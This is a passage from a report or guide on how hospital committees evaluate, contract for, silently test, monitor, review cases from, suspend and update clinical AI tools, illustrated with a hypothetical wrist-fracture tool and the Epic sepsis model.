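Experienced members may also come to think like staff. Suppose one of the two representatives, after six years on the committee, switches to B because she knows how full the clinic is. She may have learned something that would persuade other patients too, or she may have stopped asking why the clinic is full. To find out, the hospital could give new members and a sample of patients the same figures and the same facts about the waiting list. If they still chose A, she might have grown closer to her colleagues than to the patients she represents. Fixed terms would limit this risk but waste some of the training, so the two members' terms should end in different years.

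## What the committee decides before a system is used on patients

A hospital AI committee has seven decisions to make before a system goes live, while the hospital can still walk away.

| Decision | Papers the committee needs | Who is best placed to answer | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the problem merit an AI system? | Counts of the problem, a description of current care, the cost of simpler remedies | Staff who do the work, patients who have had the problem | Continue, try another remedy, drop the idea |
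| Are the data and the target right? | The provider's account of the training data and of what the system predicts | Clinicians and data scientists, with patients on whether the target reflects their needs | Accept, limit to some patients, reject |
| Is the provider's evidence good enough? | Validation studies, the CE documents, the version number | Data scientists, clinicians in the specialty | Accept, ask for more, reject |
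| Does the contract protect the hospital and its patients? | The draft contract | Lawyers, engineers, the data protection officer | Sign, renegotiate, walk away |
| Does the system work on local patients? | Results on past cases and from a silent evaluation | Data scientists, clinicians who confirm the diagnoses | Continue, change the threshold, withdraw |
| How will clinicians use it? | Screenshots, a training plan, a step-by-step account of a shift | The nurses and doctors who will use it | Continue, change the workflow, delay |
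| Should use begin? | All of the above and a monitoring plan | The whole committee | Start everywhere, start in one department, refuse |

The order of the questions matters because a good answer to a later question cannot make up for a bad answer to an earlier one. For example, a fracture tool could pass every local test and still waste money in a department that rarely misses a fracture.

### The problem and the target

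The committee can decide only on systems it knows about. Renner and colleagues therefore recommend a single entry point for all proposals, which can be as simple as one email address. Some AI comes as part of another purchase, such as a module in a new ultrasound machine, so they also want tender documents to require suppliers to declare any AI component.

Their draft guide starts after a hospital has established a need and chosen a product, so it offers little help with the first decision. The articles that Hussein and colleagues reviewed also give little guidance on it. Most mention the importance of clear objectives, but only a few explain how to set them. One of these advises hospitals to specify in advance which patient outcomes would count as success.

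Simple counts can help the committee judge how much a tool could benefit patients. Suppose an emergency department treats 480 wrist fractures a year and misses 24 on the night, and a radiologist who reads the X-rays the next morning finds 20 of those. At best, a fracture tool would spare 20 patients a year a night's delay and find four fractures that would otherwise go untreated. The committee can compare this with the cost of having a radiologist read the evening's X-rays from home. Patient members can say how bad a night with an untreated fracture is, which the counts do not measure.

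The committee then asks what the system learned to predict, and from which patients. Hussein and colleagues give the example of a widely used public collection of chest X-rays in which 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. A model trained on these images may learn to recognise the tube. It would then do well in tests on similar images but badly on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A radiologist on the committee could ask the provider for the system's results in untreated patients only.

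### What the provider can prove

Many products reach the market with little published evidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 eye-imaging products sold in Europe, Australia and America. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence that they worked, and eight had just one validation study. Of the 131 studies, only 38% were independent of the manufacturer and only 27% reported the software version tested. Without the version, a committee often cannot tell whether a study describes the product on offer.

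Evidence of benefit to patients is rarer still. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on an analysis of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Researchers had evaluated three of them for clinical effectiveness, and 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial.

It makes sense for a committee to ask for stronger evidence when fewer people will check a tool's output. If a tool looks for fractures on X-rays that a radiologist will read the next morning, the committee might accept an independent study of the current version and then test the tool locally. If software clears images that nobody will read, the committee should ask for a clinical trial. Requiring a trial for every tool would mean refusing almost all of them, including some that probably help.

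### What to put in the contract

Renner and colleagues advise hospitals not to sign a contract for a product if its compliance for the intended use is doubtful, if the hospital still cannot understand how it works, if there is no proof that it was validated in the intended patients, or if it is unclear where the data go.

Hospitals often sign a contract before testing whether the tool works locally. The draft therefore proposes a calibration period, during which the hospital can withdraw without penalty if the tool does not suit its setting. In a trial of about a month, the hospital can check the technical integration and gather users' first impressions. Renner and colleagues consider it important that care staff and patient or ethics representatives help evaluate algorithms that have a large effect on care.

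A month is too short to measure accuracy, though. In a department with 40 wrist fractures a month, chance could easily make a tool with 80% sensitivity look like one with 90%. If one fracture in ten is a child's, the month would include only about four children. The right to withdraw should therefore last until the hospital has seen an agreed number of fractures.

The draft also suggests a performance clause, under which the hospital pays only if the system reaches an agreed level. If payment depended on sensitivity alone, the provider could earn it by lowering the threshold, which would give the department more false alarms. The hospital and provider should therefore also agree in the contract on a minimum specificity and on who decides which patients really had a fracture.

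Other contract terms matter mostly when something goes wrong. The contract can set a deadline for repairs and a minimum availability. The draft's example of 99.9% for a critical tool still allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. The contract should require the provider to open its logs after an incident and to warn the hospital if it sees staff using the system for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The contract can't transfer medical responsibility to the provider.

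Patient members may care most about what happens to patients' data. A provider needs the hospital's prior written agreement to reuse the data for its own purposes, such as training its next model. Renner and colleagues recommend that the contract contain a closed list of those purposes. A committee could approve reuse to improve the fracture tool but refuse it for an unrelated product.

### Why local tests matter: the Epic sepsis model

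The sepsis model that failed its first independent evaluation came from Epic, an American company that supplies electronic patient records. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital.

The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It therefore missed 1,709 cases, and staff responding to its alerts would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

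A hospital could have found this out with far fewer records. Among 1,500 past stays with the same rate of sepsis, about 100 would involve sepsis, and the model would miss about 67 of those. An analyst, with a clinician to confirm the diagnoses, could have done this check in a few weeks and warned the hospital before any nurse received an alert.

Cary and colleagues cite the model's poor results as evidence of what can happen when nobody represents frontline care. The case only partly supports this, because the missed cases were found by counting.

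Epic has since changed the model. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had revised its definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. This should make the model fit each hospital better, but the hospital then has to test it on other local patients, because a model usually performs better on the data it was trained on.

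Many hospitals still do not test AI systems locally. According to Hussein and colleagues, about two thirds of American hospitals with predictive models check them for accuracy and half check them for bias. In Europe, the AI Act does not require a hospital to measure a system's performance before using it.

The French draft recommends a test even for products with a CE mark. At a minimum, Renner and colleagues want the hospital to try the system on local cases that represent its patients by sex and age, and on unusual cases such as rare diseases. They also want the test standardised where possible, so that staff can repeat it after a major update. The hospital should use fictitious or anonymised data where possible, since using identifiable records may require formalities with CNIL. That protects patients, but fictitious cases cannot show how the system performs on the hospital's real ones.

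### Silent evaluation

A test on past records can make a system look more accurate than it will be in use. For example, a laboratory might take a blood sample at nine and enter the result at noon, but the record shows only the time of the sample. In the test, a deterioration score calculated for ten o'clock would include a result that was not available until noon.

Silent evaluation avoids this because the system has to work with whatever data have arrived. An engineer connects it to the hospital's live data and sends its outputs to a file that treating staff cannot open. Once the patients' outcomes are clear, clinicians who have not seen the outputs decide who had the condition, and an analyst compares their decisions with the outputs. *DEPLOYR* describes software that handled the technical part of this process at Stanford, where several models ran silently in the live record system whenever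 a clinician clicked certain buttons.

When a system runs without anyone acting on its alerts, the hospital learns how often data arrive late, how many alerts a ward would get on each shift, and how the error rates differ between groups of patients. The error figures are also easier to interpret than those from later use, because responses to the alerts haven't changed what happened to the patients.

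*The silent trial* describes a test of a model for blocked kidneys and lists what a hospital needs to run one: enough patients, people who understand AI, somewhere to store the data and the model, and a clinician who will champion the project. Even then, the answers used to check the model may be unreliable. In that test, a kidney counted as blocked if the patient had surgery, but surgery also depends on the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgment, so a model could disagree with the surgeon and be right.

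Time is the other constraint. The department with 40 wrist fractures a month would need about ten weeks to collect 100 fractures, but about two years to collect 100 in children. *AI as an intervention* suggests shortening a silent trial by measuring an earlier event that correlates with the outcome of interest. For a deterioration score, that might be a transfer to intensive care instead of a death. This method is only as reliable as the correlation, which may be weaker because doctors may also transfer patients as a precaution.

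Before the silent run begins, the committee has to decide whether anyone should see the system's scores while it is under way. The system may give a very high score to a patient whom staff believe to be well. Telling the ward about an unproven score could lead to needless treatment, but if the score is right, the patient could die because nobody was told. One compromise is for a doctor outside the ward to review the few highest scores each day and intervene only if the patient's record independently supports concern. These interventions make the results of the run slightly less reliable, but patient members may well find that acceptable.

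A silent evaluation cannot show how people will react to the outputs. Researchers could study reactions separately during the same months, for example by adding incorrect boxes to old X-rays.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. The overwhelming majority reported technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what clinicians on site had established about the patient, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked. The trials reported relatively little about how people interact with the system or about involving those it affects. Hospitals may study these things without publishing the results, but a committee will find few published examples to copy.

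Silent evaluation has no formal guidelines, and researchers do not agree on a name for it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* likewise concludes that methods vary and are not standardised. An international group called Project CANAIRI is preparing guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. In the group's paper *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap in knowledge. Until the guidance appears, a committee should write down before the evaluation starts which results would make it stop, because its members will be tempted to explain away a bad figure after months of work.

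### How clinicians will use the system

Guidance covers this decision less often than the earlier ones. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites an analysis of 25 frameworks for putting clinical AI into practice, of which 84% covered planning but only 52% covered fitting the system into clinical work.

Research on real use is scarce too. *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) screened 10,875 articles from before June 2022 and found only 13 that described in enough detail how hospitals had introduced such systems. Common obstacles were outputs that users could not interpret, poor data, a bad fit with the workflow, and users who lacked the skill or motivation. Asking users early and repeatedly what they needed helped, as did having respected colleagues recommend the system. These findings come mostly from American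 emergency and critical care and predate today's language models.

A committee can learn more by considering how a tool would be used during one shift. For the fracture tool, it would ask whether the doctor looks at the X-ray before the boxes appear, what she does if she disagrees with the tool at three in the morning, and how long the boxes take to arrive. It should also ask what the screen shows when the tool receives an image it cannot handle, such as a wrist in a plaster cast. *From model failure to system harm* recommends that systems define in advance how they deal with such inputs, including by giving no answer. If the screen looked the same for "no fracture found" as for "not analysed", the doctor might think the tool had checked the image and found no fracture when it had not analysed it.

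A bad answer here need not end the project. The committee could require the doctor to record her own reading first, ask the provider to change the screen, or delay the launch until the night staff are trained.

### The decision to begin

If the committee approves a system, it should state exactly what it has approved. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* gives a useful list: the intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses, the data the system depends on, the clinician in charge, what staff will monitor and how often, how they report incidents, and the procedure for updates. The hospital should keep its own record of the version it runs rather than rely on the provider's.

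Even a careful review can have no effect if someone else makes the decision. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024) notes that top management or individual business owners may make the final decision to purchase and implement a tool, and that they need to take the committee's recommendations seriously. A hospital could encourage them to do so by refusing to pay any AI invoice that lacks the committee's approval number.

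Few hospitals publish how often their committees decide against using a system. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports early results from one large American health system, which made ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy across nine applications. The health system counted the decision not to deploy as a success, along with the deployments. This is a sensible approach, because a committee that measures success only by the number of launches has a reason to approve weak systems.

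### Duke's checkpoints and Stanford's interviews

Duke Health has an unusually detailed procedure called ABCDS Oversight, after "algorithm-based clinical decision support". Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists as co-chairs the medical school's vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of the health system's technology arm. The chairs of the subcommittees on regulation, evaluation and implementation are also members. The committee keeps a register of algorithms and, according to Duke Health, reviews them at checkpoints from development or purchase to monitoring.

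A system passes through four stages: development, silent evaluation, demonstration and general deployment. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes the first two. During development, the project team measures the model's performance on past data, including by internal and external validation. The team then runs a silent evaluation on new patients.

Duke also has a shorter route, called the fast track. A draft of Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) lists the evidence that a fast-track team may submit at a readiness checkpoint and a later checkpoint.

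| Subject | Readiness checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Overall case | A recommendation, with the likely effects of false positives, false negatives and invented content | The same |
| Safety and value | Results on new patients, a check on a small representative group, an updated risk analysis, an account of missing data | A check on a small representative group, a report on performance, clinical effect and uptake |
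| Monitoring | A plan with measures, frequency and criteria for updating or retiring the tool | An updated plan if needed |
| Use and regulation | A training plan, screenshots, documents on the tool's regulatory status if relevant | Nothing specified |
| Transparency | A registration form, a fact sheet for users, a record of changes that might affect regulation | A registration form, a record of such changes if relevant |

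For products the FDA has already cleared, the team can add results from a test environment and details of how it configured the product. The reviewers may also require research ethics approval before clinical use, which lets Duke treat an uncertain deployment as research, with the protections that research brings.

The strength of this procedure is that the team must plan for the tool's retirement before anyone uses it. But the document lists "potential" evidence and sets no pass marks, so reviewers decide how many false alarms are too many. Nothing on the list requires the team to ask patients for their views, on false alarms or anything else.

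It is also hard to tell how strict the reviewers are. The published figure of 52 models under the procedure does not separate approvals from refusals. In *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, Hujber quotes the programme's director, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, as saying that Duke does not go ahead with a tool if the answers are unclear or its risks outweigh its benefits. The article appeared on the university's fundraising site and gives no examples of rejected tools.

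Stanford Health Care relies more on talking to people. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan and colleagues, 2024) describes its method for assessing whether tools are fair, useful and reliable models (FURM). Assessors interview the people involved to find conflicts between their values, simulate how useful the tool would be in practice, and estimate whether the hospital can afford to keep it running. Of the first six tools they assessed, two had moved on to planning and implementation. The 14 patients Stanford later recruited help with the ethical part of the assessment.

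Interviews could reveal things that Duke's paperwork might never show, for instance that managers want a deterioration score to free up beds while nurses want it to justify more staff. But Duke's reviewers also ask for figures after a system is in use, and interviews held before adoption can't replace that. A hospital with the resources could do both, starting with the interviews because they help it decide whether it needs the tool.

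### Buying a finished product

Duke's first stage includes development, so its committee can influence the design of models built there. But most hospitals buy at least some of their systems. By the time a committee sees a fracture tool from a vendor, the vendor has already decided what it should detect, collected the X-rays, labelled the fractures and designed the screen. The committee can refuse the tool, but it can't add more children's X-rays to the training data.

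The hospital can still use purchase terms to gain some control over how the tool works locally. It can insist on access to the scores and on an adjustable threshold, so that its committee can decide how to balance missed fractures against false alarms. It can exclude children until the provider has validated the tool for them. It can also require the provider to attend regular case reviews with clinicians and patients, which would in effect create a human warranty committee by contract. A small hospital negotiating alone may lack the bargaining power to get any of these terms, particularly from a provider with thousands of customers.

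Shared regional committees would have more bargaining power. Renner and colleagues suggest that groups of hospitals negotiate together, and that central purchasing bodies supply model contracts. Sharing also makes testing faster. Ten hospitals like the one in the example would together see 100 fractures in children in about ten weeks, while one hospital would take two years. Under the draft, professional bodies or hospitals with the right expertise could test systems for others or supply sets of test cases. Each hospital would still need to do a short check of its own.

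A hospital and its committee cannot change the system's target, training data or default threshold; they can only refuse to buy it. Only people working with the provider can change these before the product exists, so WHO's idea of upstream supervision is most useful at that stage. But the provider would choose and probably pay the clinicians and patients involved, and it could ignore their advice without any hospital finding out.

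Buyers could reduce that problem by asking the provider to show, along with its validation studies, who took part in its discussions, what they asked for and what the provider changed. A regional group could go further and make its purchase conditional on nominating some of the participants for the next version. The provider would then hear from people it had not picked, and the hospitals would know what to look for when the new version arrived.

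## Reviewing cases after the system is in use

A human warranty committee reviews cases that a single AI system has already handled. No statute specifies who calls the meetings, how often they take place or which files the members examine, so each hospital has to write its own procedure.

### How a review could work

For the fracture tool, the hospital's quality manager would be a sensible choice to call the meetings, because she has no stake in the tool and can get both its logs and the patient files. Meeting every three months leaves time to collect cases, although a tool used 20,000 times a year will handle about 5,000 patients between meetings.

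The hospital should choose the cases itself, since a supplier could leave out the embarrassing ones. Someone then removes names, dates of birth and hospital numbers, including any printed on X-rays. This does not always hide who the patient is. In their advice on chatbots, Renner and colleagues warn that a medical history can identify a person with a rare disease.

Making the files completely anonymous would also be a mistake, because somebody has to phone the patient if the reviewers find an untreated fracture. One person outside the committee should therefore keep a list that links case numbers to names. The list means the files remain personal data, and under the February draft of the French guide, a hospital must inform patients if it reuses their data to evaluate a system.

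Two radiologists should read each X-ray separately before they see the tool's boxes or the first doctor's decision, because readers who see a machine's answer first tend to adopt it. They also should not know what happened to the patient, because a hairline crack looks obvious to someone who knows the patient came back in pain. A third radiologist or a later scan can settle disagreements, and the committee should record how many there were. If two experts disagree about 20 X-rays in 100, a finding that the tool was wrong on three of the 100 depends heavily on who read them.

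Before a committee reviews cases from a tool that detects wrist fractures, its patient members can help decide which errors count as serious, even though they can't diagnose a fracture themselves. A radiologist might consider an unnecessary week in a splint trivial, but a patient who couldn't work that week might disagree. After the review, patient members can ask whether anyone told the people whose fractures the tool missed.

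The supplier receives each confirmed error with the case number, the software version, the tool's output and the reviewers' reasons. It should reply in writing by an agreed date, and the committee should test any correction on cases the supplier has never received. If the supplier trains its next version on all the reviewed X-rays, good results on them will prove very little.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations held between therapy sessions. It lists signs that findings are leading to improvements: changed thresholds, changes in how the AI responds, and growing agreement between automated and human evaluation. The last sign is the least reliable, because agreement would also grow if the human reviewers began to defer to the automated scores.

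A fault found in one hospital's system probably exists in every hospital using the same version. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that separate stores of data may limit monitoring across organisations. Often only the supplier knows which other hospitals use the product, so the contract should require the supplier to warn them.

### The AP-HP label and other examples

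The Paris public hospitals, AP-HP, and Ethik-IA launched a label for compliance with human warranty on 1 February 2023. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* (2023) reported that eleven pilot schemes already existed, in fields such as drug side-effect monitoring and oral health. Supporters also point to a dental committee at UFSBD, a French oral health organisation.

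The news report omits the label's criteria, how often the pilot committees met, how many cases they reviewed and what they found. It also repeats the claim that the 2021 bioethics law introduced human warranty, which suggests the report relied on the promoters' account.

The fullest description of the method also comes from a promoter. In *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, Gruson calls human warranty very operational and says supervision should cover only critical points because having people check every step would block innovation. He does not describe any reviewed cases. When the article appeared in August 2022, he was a co-founder of Ethik-IA and directed the health programme of Luminess, a company that digitises medical records and whose AI work the article promotes.

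Ethik-IA devised the method, helped to launch the label and publicised both. None of this makes the account false, and somebody has to develop a method before others can test it. A label could provide better evidence if every committee that held it had to publish how many cases it reviewed, how many serious errors it found, and how long the supplier took to correct them.

Hospital imaging departments have set up their own groups. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study in Northern Ireland, cites a Radiology AI Council that oversees the introduction of AI in a large clinical centre, and a similar Dutch group that helps colleagues form realistic expectations of the software they use. Both tasks are useful, but neither requires a group to review past scans. Both the clinicians and the members of the public interviewed wanted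 people to lead the quality assurance of any tool used in care, and wanted to know how well the model was performing.

While introducing a fracture detection system, an NHS trust studied cases in which its clinicians disagreed with the system's findings. According to *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, the trust used what it learned from this and its other AI projects to write a checklist for future ones. Radiologists, nurses, data scientists and AI developers helped refine the checklist, but the paper does not list patients among the contributors.

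### How many cases to read

Suppose 1% of the fracture tool's outputs are seriously wrong. The chance that 50 randomly chosen cases are all free of serious error is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. A committee that reads 50 random cases therefore has only about a 39% chance of seeing at least one serious error.

| Random cases read | Chance of at least one serious error, if the rate is 1% | Highest plausible rate if the committee finds none |
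|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | About 6% |
| 100 | 63% | About 3% |
| 300 | 95% | About 1% |

The last column shows the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain at least one error 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the same rate. If a committee finds nothing wrong in 50 cases, the tool could still be seriously wrong for one patient in 17.

If two radiologists each read 300 X-rays at three minutes per X-ray, they would need 30 hours in total, compared with five hours for 50 X-rays. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* similarly argues that occasional review of chat messages by clinicians is likely to miss important kinds of failure, while review of every message would tire the reviewers and lead to mistakes.

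A committee can find more errors for the same effort by reviewing the cases most likely to contain them. Suppose the tool handles 20,000 X-rays a year and makes serious errors on 200. The doctor and the tool disagree on 400 X-rays, including 100 of those 200. A random sample of 50 from the 400 disagreements would contain about 12 serious errors on average, while a random sample of 50 from all 20,000 would contain half an error. With a dozen errors to compare, the reviewers may notice that most involve children or one X-ray machine.

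A committee can't estimate how often a tool fails from cases it chose because something looked odd about them. Suppose 1% of the tool's outputs are seriously wrong, and the committee finds serious errors in 12 of 50 such cases. If it treated those cases as representative, it would conclude that 24% of all outputs are seriously wrong.

The sample also leaves out the other 100 serious errors, which are among the 19,600 X-rays on which the doctor and the tool agreed. These errors are the most likely to have affected patients, because nobody objected to them. If doctors rely on the tool more over time, disagreements might fall from 400 to 200 without the tool getting any better.

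A committee that has the resources should therefore sample the disagreements and the remaining cases separately. Suppose it reads 50 of the disagreements and finds 12 serious errors, then reads 300 random cases from the rest and finds two. Scaling up gives an estimate of 96 errors among the 400 disagreements and about 131 among the other 19,600 cases, or 227 in all, a rate of 1.1%. The estimate of 131 is very uncertain because it is based on only two errors, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 470. Combining several quarters' samples would narrow the range, provided that the tool had not changed in the meantime.

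The hospital has to record disagreements before it can sample them. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that lets doctors mark each output "agree" or "disagree", correct it, flag a poor image and note what they did next. A negative rating opens a short questionnaire about the reason. The platform also logs the model version and the inputs behind each output, so a reviewer can see what the doctor saw. The record still depends on busy doctors rating the outputs, and those at the Saint-Luc hospital rated few of their AI assistant's answers.

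### Monitoring, incident reports and audits

Reading old cases is one of several ways to find faults, and each misses something. The February draft of the HAS and CNIL guide includes advice on all of these methods.

| Method | Advice in the draft | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring | Log every analysis, and follow indicators such as how often staff use the tool and correct its false positives | Errors for which no correct answer is on record |
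| Incident reports | Name the person who makes official reports, and add AI to internal incident forms | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Audits | Hold them regularly, and include cases the system missed | Faults too rare to appear in the audit |
| Review of disagreements | Collect cases in which doctors departed from the system's result | Errors that doctors accepted |

Automatic monitoring is the quickest form of review, but its results are hard to interpret. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, distinguish direct methods, which compare outputs with the truth, from indirect ones, which track changes in the inputs or outputs. Indirect methods don't require waiting for a diagnosis, but their relation to actual performance is "highly unpredictable". If the share of X-rays that the fracture tool marks rises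 from 18% to 30%, the X-ray machine may be faulty, or more people may have broken their wrists on icy pavements.

Stanford HAI's policy brief on radiology, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), argues that real-time monitoring can fill critical gaps in oversight. The monitoring could at least help a committee choose which weeks to examine first.

Incident reports reveal problems that no engineer thought to measure. Serious incidents with medical devices go to the medicines agency, but Renner and colleagues acknowledge that the reporting route still needs clarifying for AI that is neither a medical device nor high-risk. If note-drafting software invents an allergy, there might therefore be no obvious national body to report it to. They suggest that hospitals report such incidents to the supplier and set up an internal "algorithmovigilance" procedure for those with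 a significant clinical risk.

Somebody also has to recognise an error before it can be reported. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* concludes that complaints and sentinel events (cases of serious harm that prompt an investigation) are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative AI. If the tool misses a fracture, the patient may go to another hospital, where nobody knows that software read the first X-ray.

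Audits of missed cases can find errors that both the doctor and the tool made, which a list of their disagreements would not include. For example, an emergency department could list everyone who returned within a month with pain in the same wrist and check what the tool had shown on the first visit. This audit would leave out patients who never came back.

Some hospitals can review cases through their existing committees. Renner and colleagues want the medical committee, the quality committee and the user committee to discuss AI, and they suggest examining incidents in morbidity and mortality reviews, where clinicians analyse deaths and complications. Patient representatives sit on the user committee, so a small hospital could invite one of them to a review when AI played a part in the case.

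### When to suspend a system

Renner and colleagues recommend that the hospital be able to deactivate the system rapidly or stop it immediately if a serious incident occurs, and that it have an established way of working without the system. They suggest rehearsing this. A rehearsal might reveal that the night staff don't know whom to call or that switching off the fracture tool also blocks access to the X-rays.

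For slower changes, a committee needs to decide in advance how much is too much. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists possible criteria, including a marked loss of calibration, unacceptable differences between groups of patients, more false positives, clinically important missed cases and harmful actions that follow from an output, but it gives no numerical limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* treats the choice of which measures should trigger action as an open research question, so for now each committee has to set its own limits.

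Suppose the committee reads 300 random cases every three months. If 1% of outputs are seriously wrong, it will find three serious errors on average. If it suspends the tool whenever it finds eight or more, it would raise a false alarm in only about 1% of reviews and would detect a rise to 3% about two times in three. But by then the tool would have made around 150 serious errors in the quarter, so a committee worried about sudden faults can't rely on this rule alone.

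Suspending a tool can also harm patients. Even if its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 75%, doctors may still find more fractures with it than without it. The committee should therefore compare care with and without the weakened tool, as well as the tool's current and past performance. It might keep the tool for adults and suspend it for children. Before lifting a suspension, the committee should know what caused the fault and have tested the correction on the hospital's cases.

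Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also look for the cause, where appropriate together with the hospital that reported the problem. A committee's case files would help because they show which version failed and on what kind of image.

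### Updates and withdrawal

A model update or a change at the hospital can bring back a fault that the committee thought it had dealt with. Baydili and colleagues recommend that each model update have validation criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to return to the old version. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* also calls for a fresh assessment, in proportion to the change, when the hospital installs new devices, alters how data reach the model, redesigns the workflow or starts to treat different patients.

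Renner and colleagues advise hospitals to require advance notice of every update, with notes on what has changed, and to try the update in a test environment where necessary. They recommend rechecking performance after a major change to the model, where applicable. They also want each hospital to keep a record of updates that users and managers can consult.

A stored set of old cases makes the check much quicker. Suppose the hospital runs both versions of the fracture tool on 1,000 past X-rays and they give different results on 40. Radiologists need to read only those 40 to see what the update has changed. If the new version is right on 25 and wrong on 15, it is better overall, but the committee should still look at who the 15 patients are. This comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make, so it does not replace the regular review.

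A committee that wants to delay an update should first ask a lawyer. According to the draft, a hospital that fails to install an update could breach its contract and release the supplier from liability for later harm. The contract should therefore let the hospital keep the old version while it tests the new one.

Withdrawal makes sense when a suspended system has a fault that the supplier can't explain or won't correct, or when the problem that justified the purchase no longer exists. Renner and colleagues say that the hospital can then ask for proof that the supplier has deleted its data. For critical systems, they suggest negotiating a transition period at purchase, such as two years for an electronic patient record. A fracture tool should need far less time, unless the department has since stopped having radiologists read X-rays the next morning.

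### How often hospitals do any of this

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. None of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. The researchers responded with a six-point checklist covering governance from design to maintenance.

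Yesil's article does not name the review or explain how its authors searched for studies and chose these 12, which makes the finding difficult to judge. The article's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" also goes further than the finding. A hospital might review cases every month without mentioning it in a paper about the launch, particularly if its researchers submitted the paper soon afterwards. But researchers proud of their safeguards would have had good reason to describe them. Someone could check by asking each of the 12 teams for the date and minutes of its latest review.

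Even if none of the 12 deployments had such a mechanism, 12 is a small number. If they had been chosen at random, about one in five of all deployments could still have one. The arithmetic is the same as for a committee that finds no errors in its sample.

Andersen and colleagues searched for publications up to November 2023 and found 39 sources on monitoring the performance of clinical AI. Only nine reported any testing or use of the method in care, and only one was a guideline. But the team excluded publications that mentioned monitoring without giving technical details. They requested more information about four papers and received one reply. The count of nine is therefore better evidence of what researchers publish than of what hospitals do.

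*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* covers 18 studies, five of which reported a formal framework for introducing the system. In one of them, the RAPIDx AI trial, doctors and nurses at several sites gave feedback while the system was in use, and the team adapted its usability features to each site. The review concludes that involving frontline staff is essential to successful adoption, but staff can readily adopt an unsafe system. Feedback may also stop when a trial ends.

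Figures on how often AI tools are withdrawn are even scarcer. One large American health system has reported retiring two, which is too few to estimate a general rate.

Finding out whether case review protects patients is harder still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found peer-reviewed publications from registered trials for only 12 of the AI devices cleared in the United States. If nobody knows how a tool affected patients before a committee made corrections, the committee will struggle to show that those corrections helped.

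Neither Gruson nor Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that a human warranty committee has changed a system or prevented harm. Committees may have done both without publishing it, since a supplier has little reason to advertise faults its customers found. The NHS trust's work shows that studying disagreements can change a hospital's procedures for later projects. Its checklist has had some early use with other imaging tools, but the trust does not count that as independent validation. The trust also does not report how many missed fractures the review prevented.
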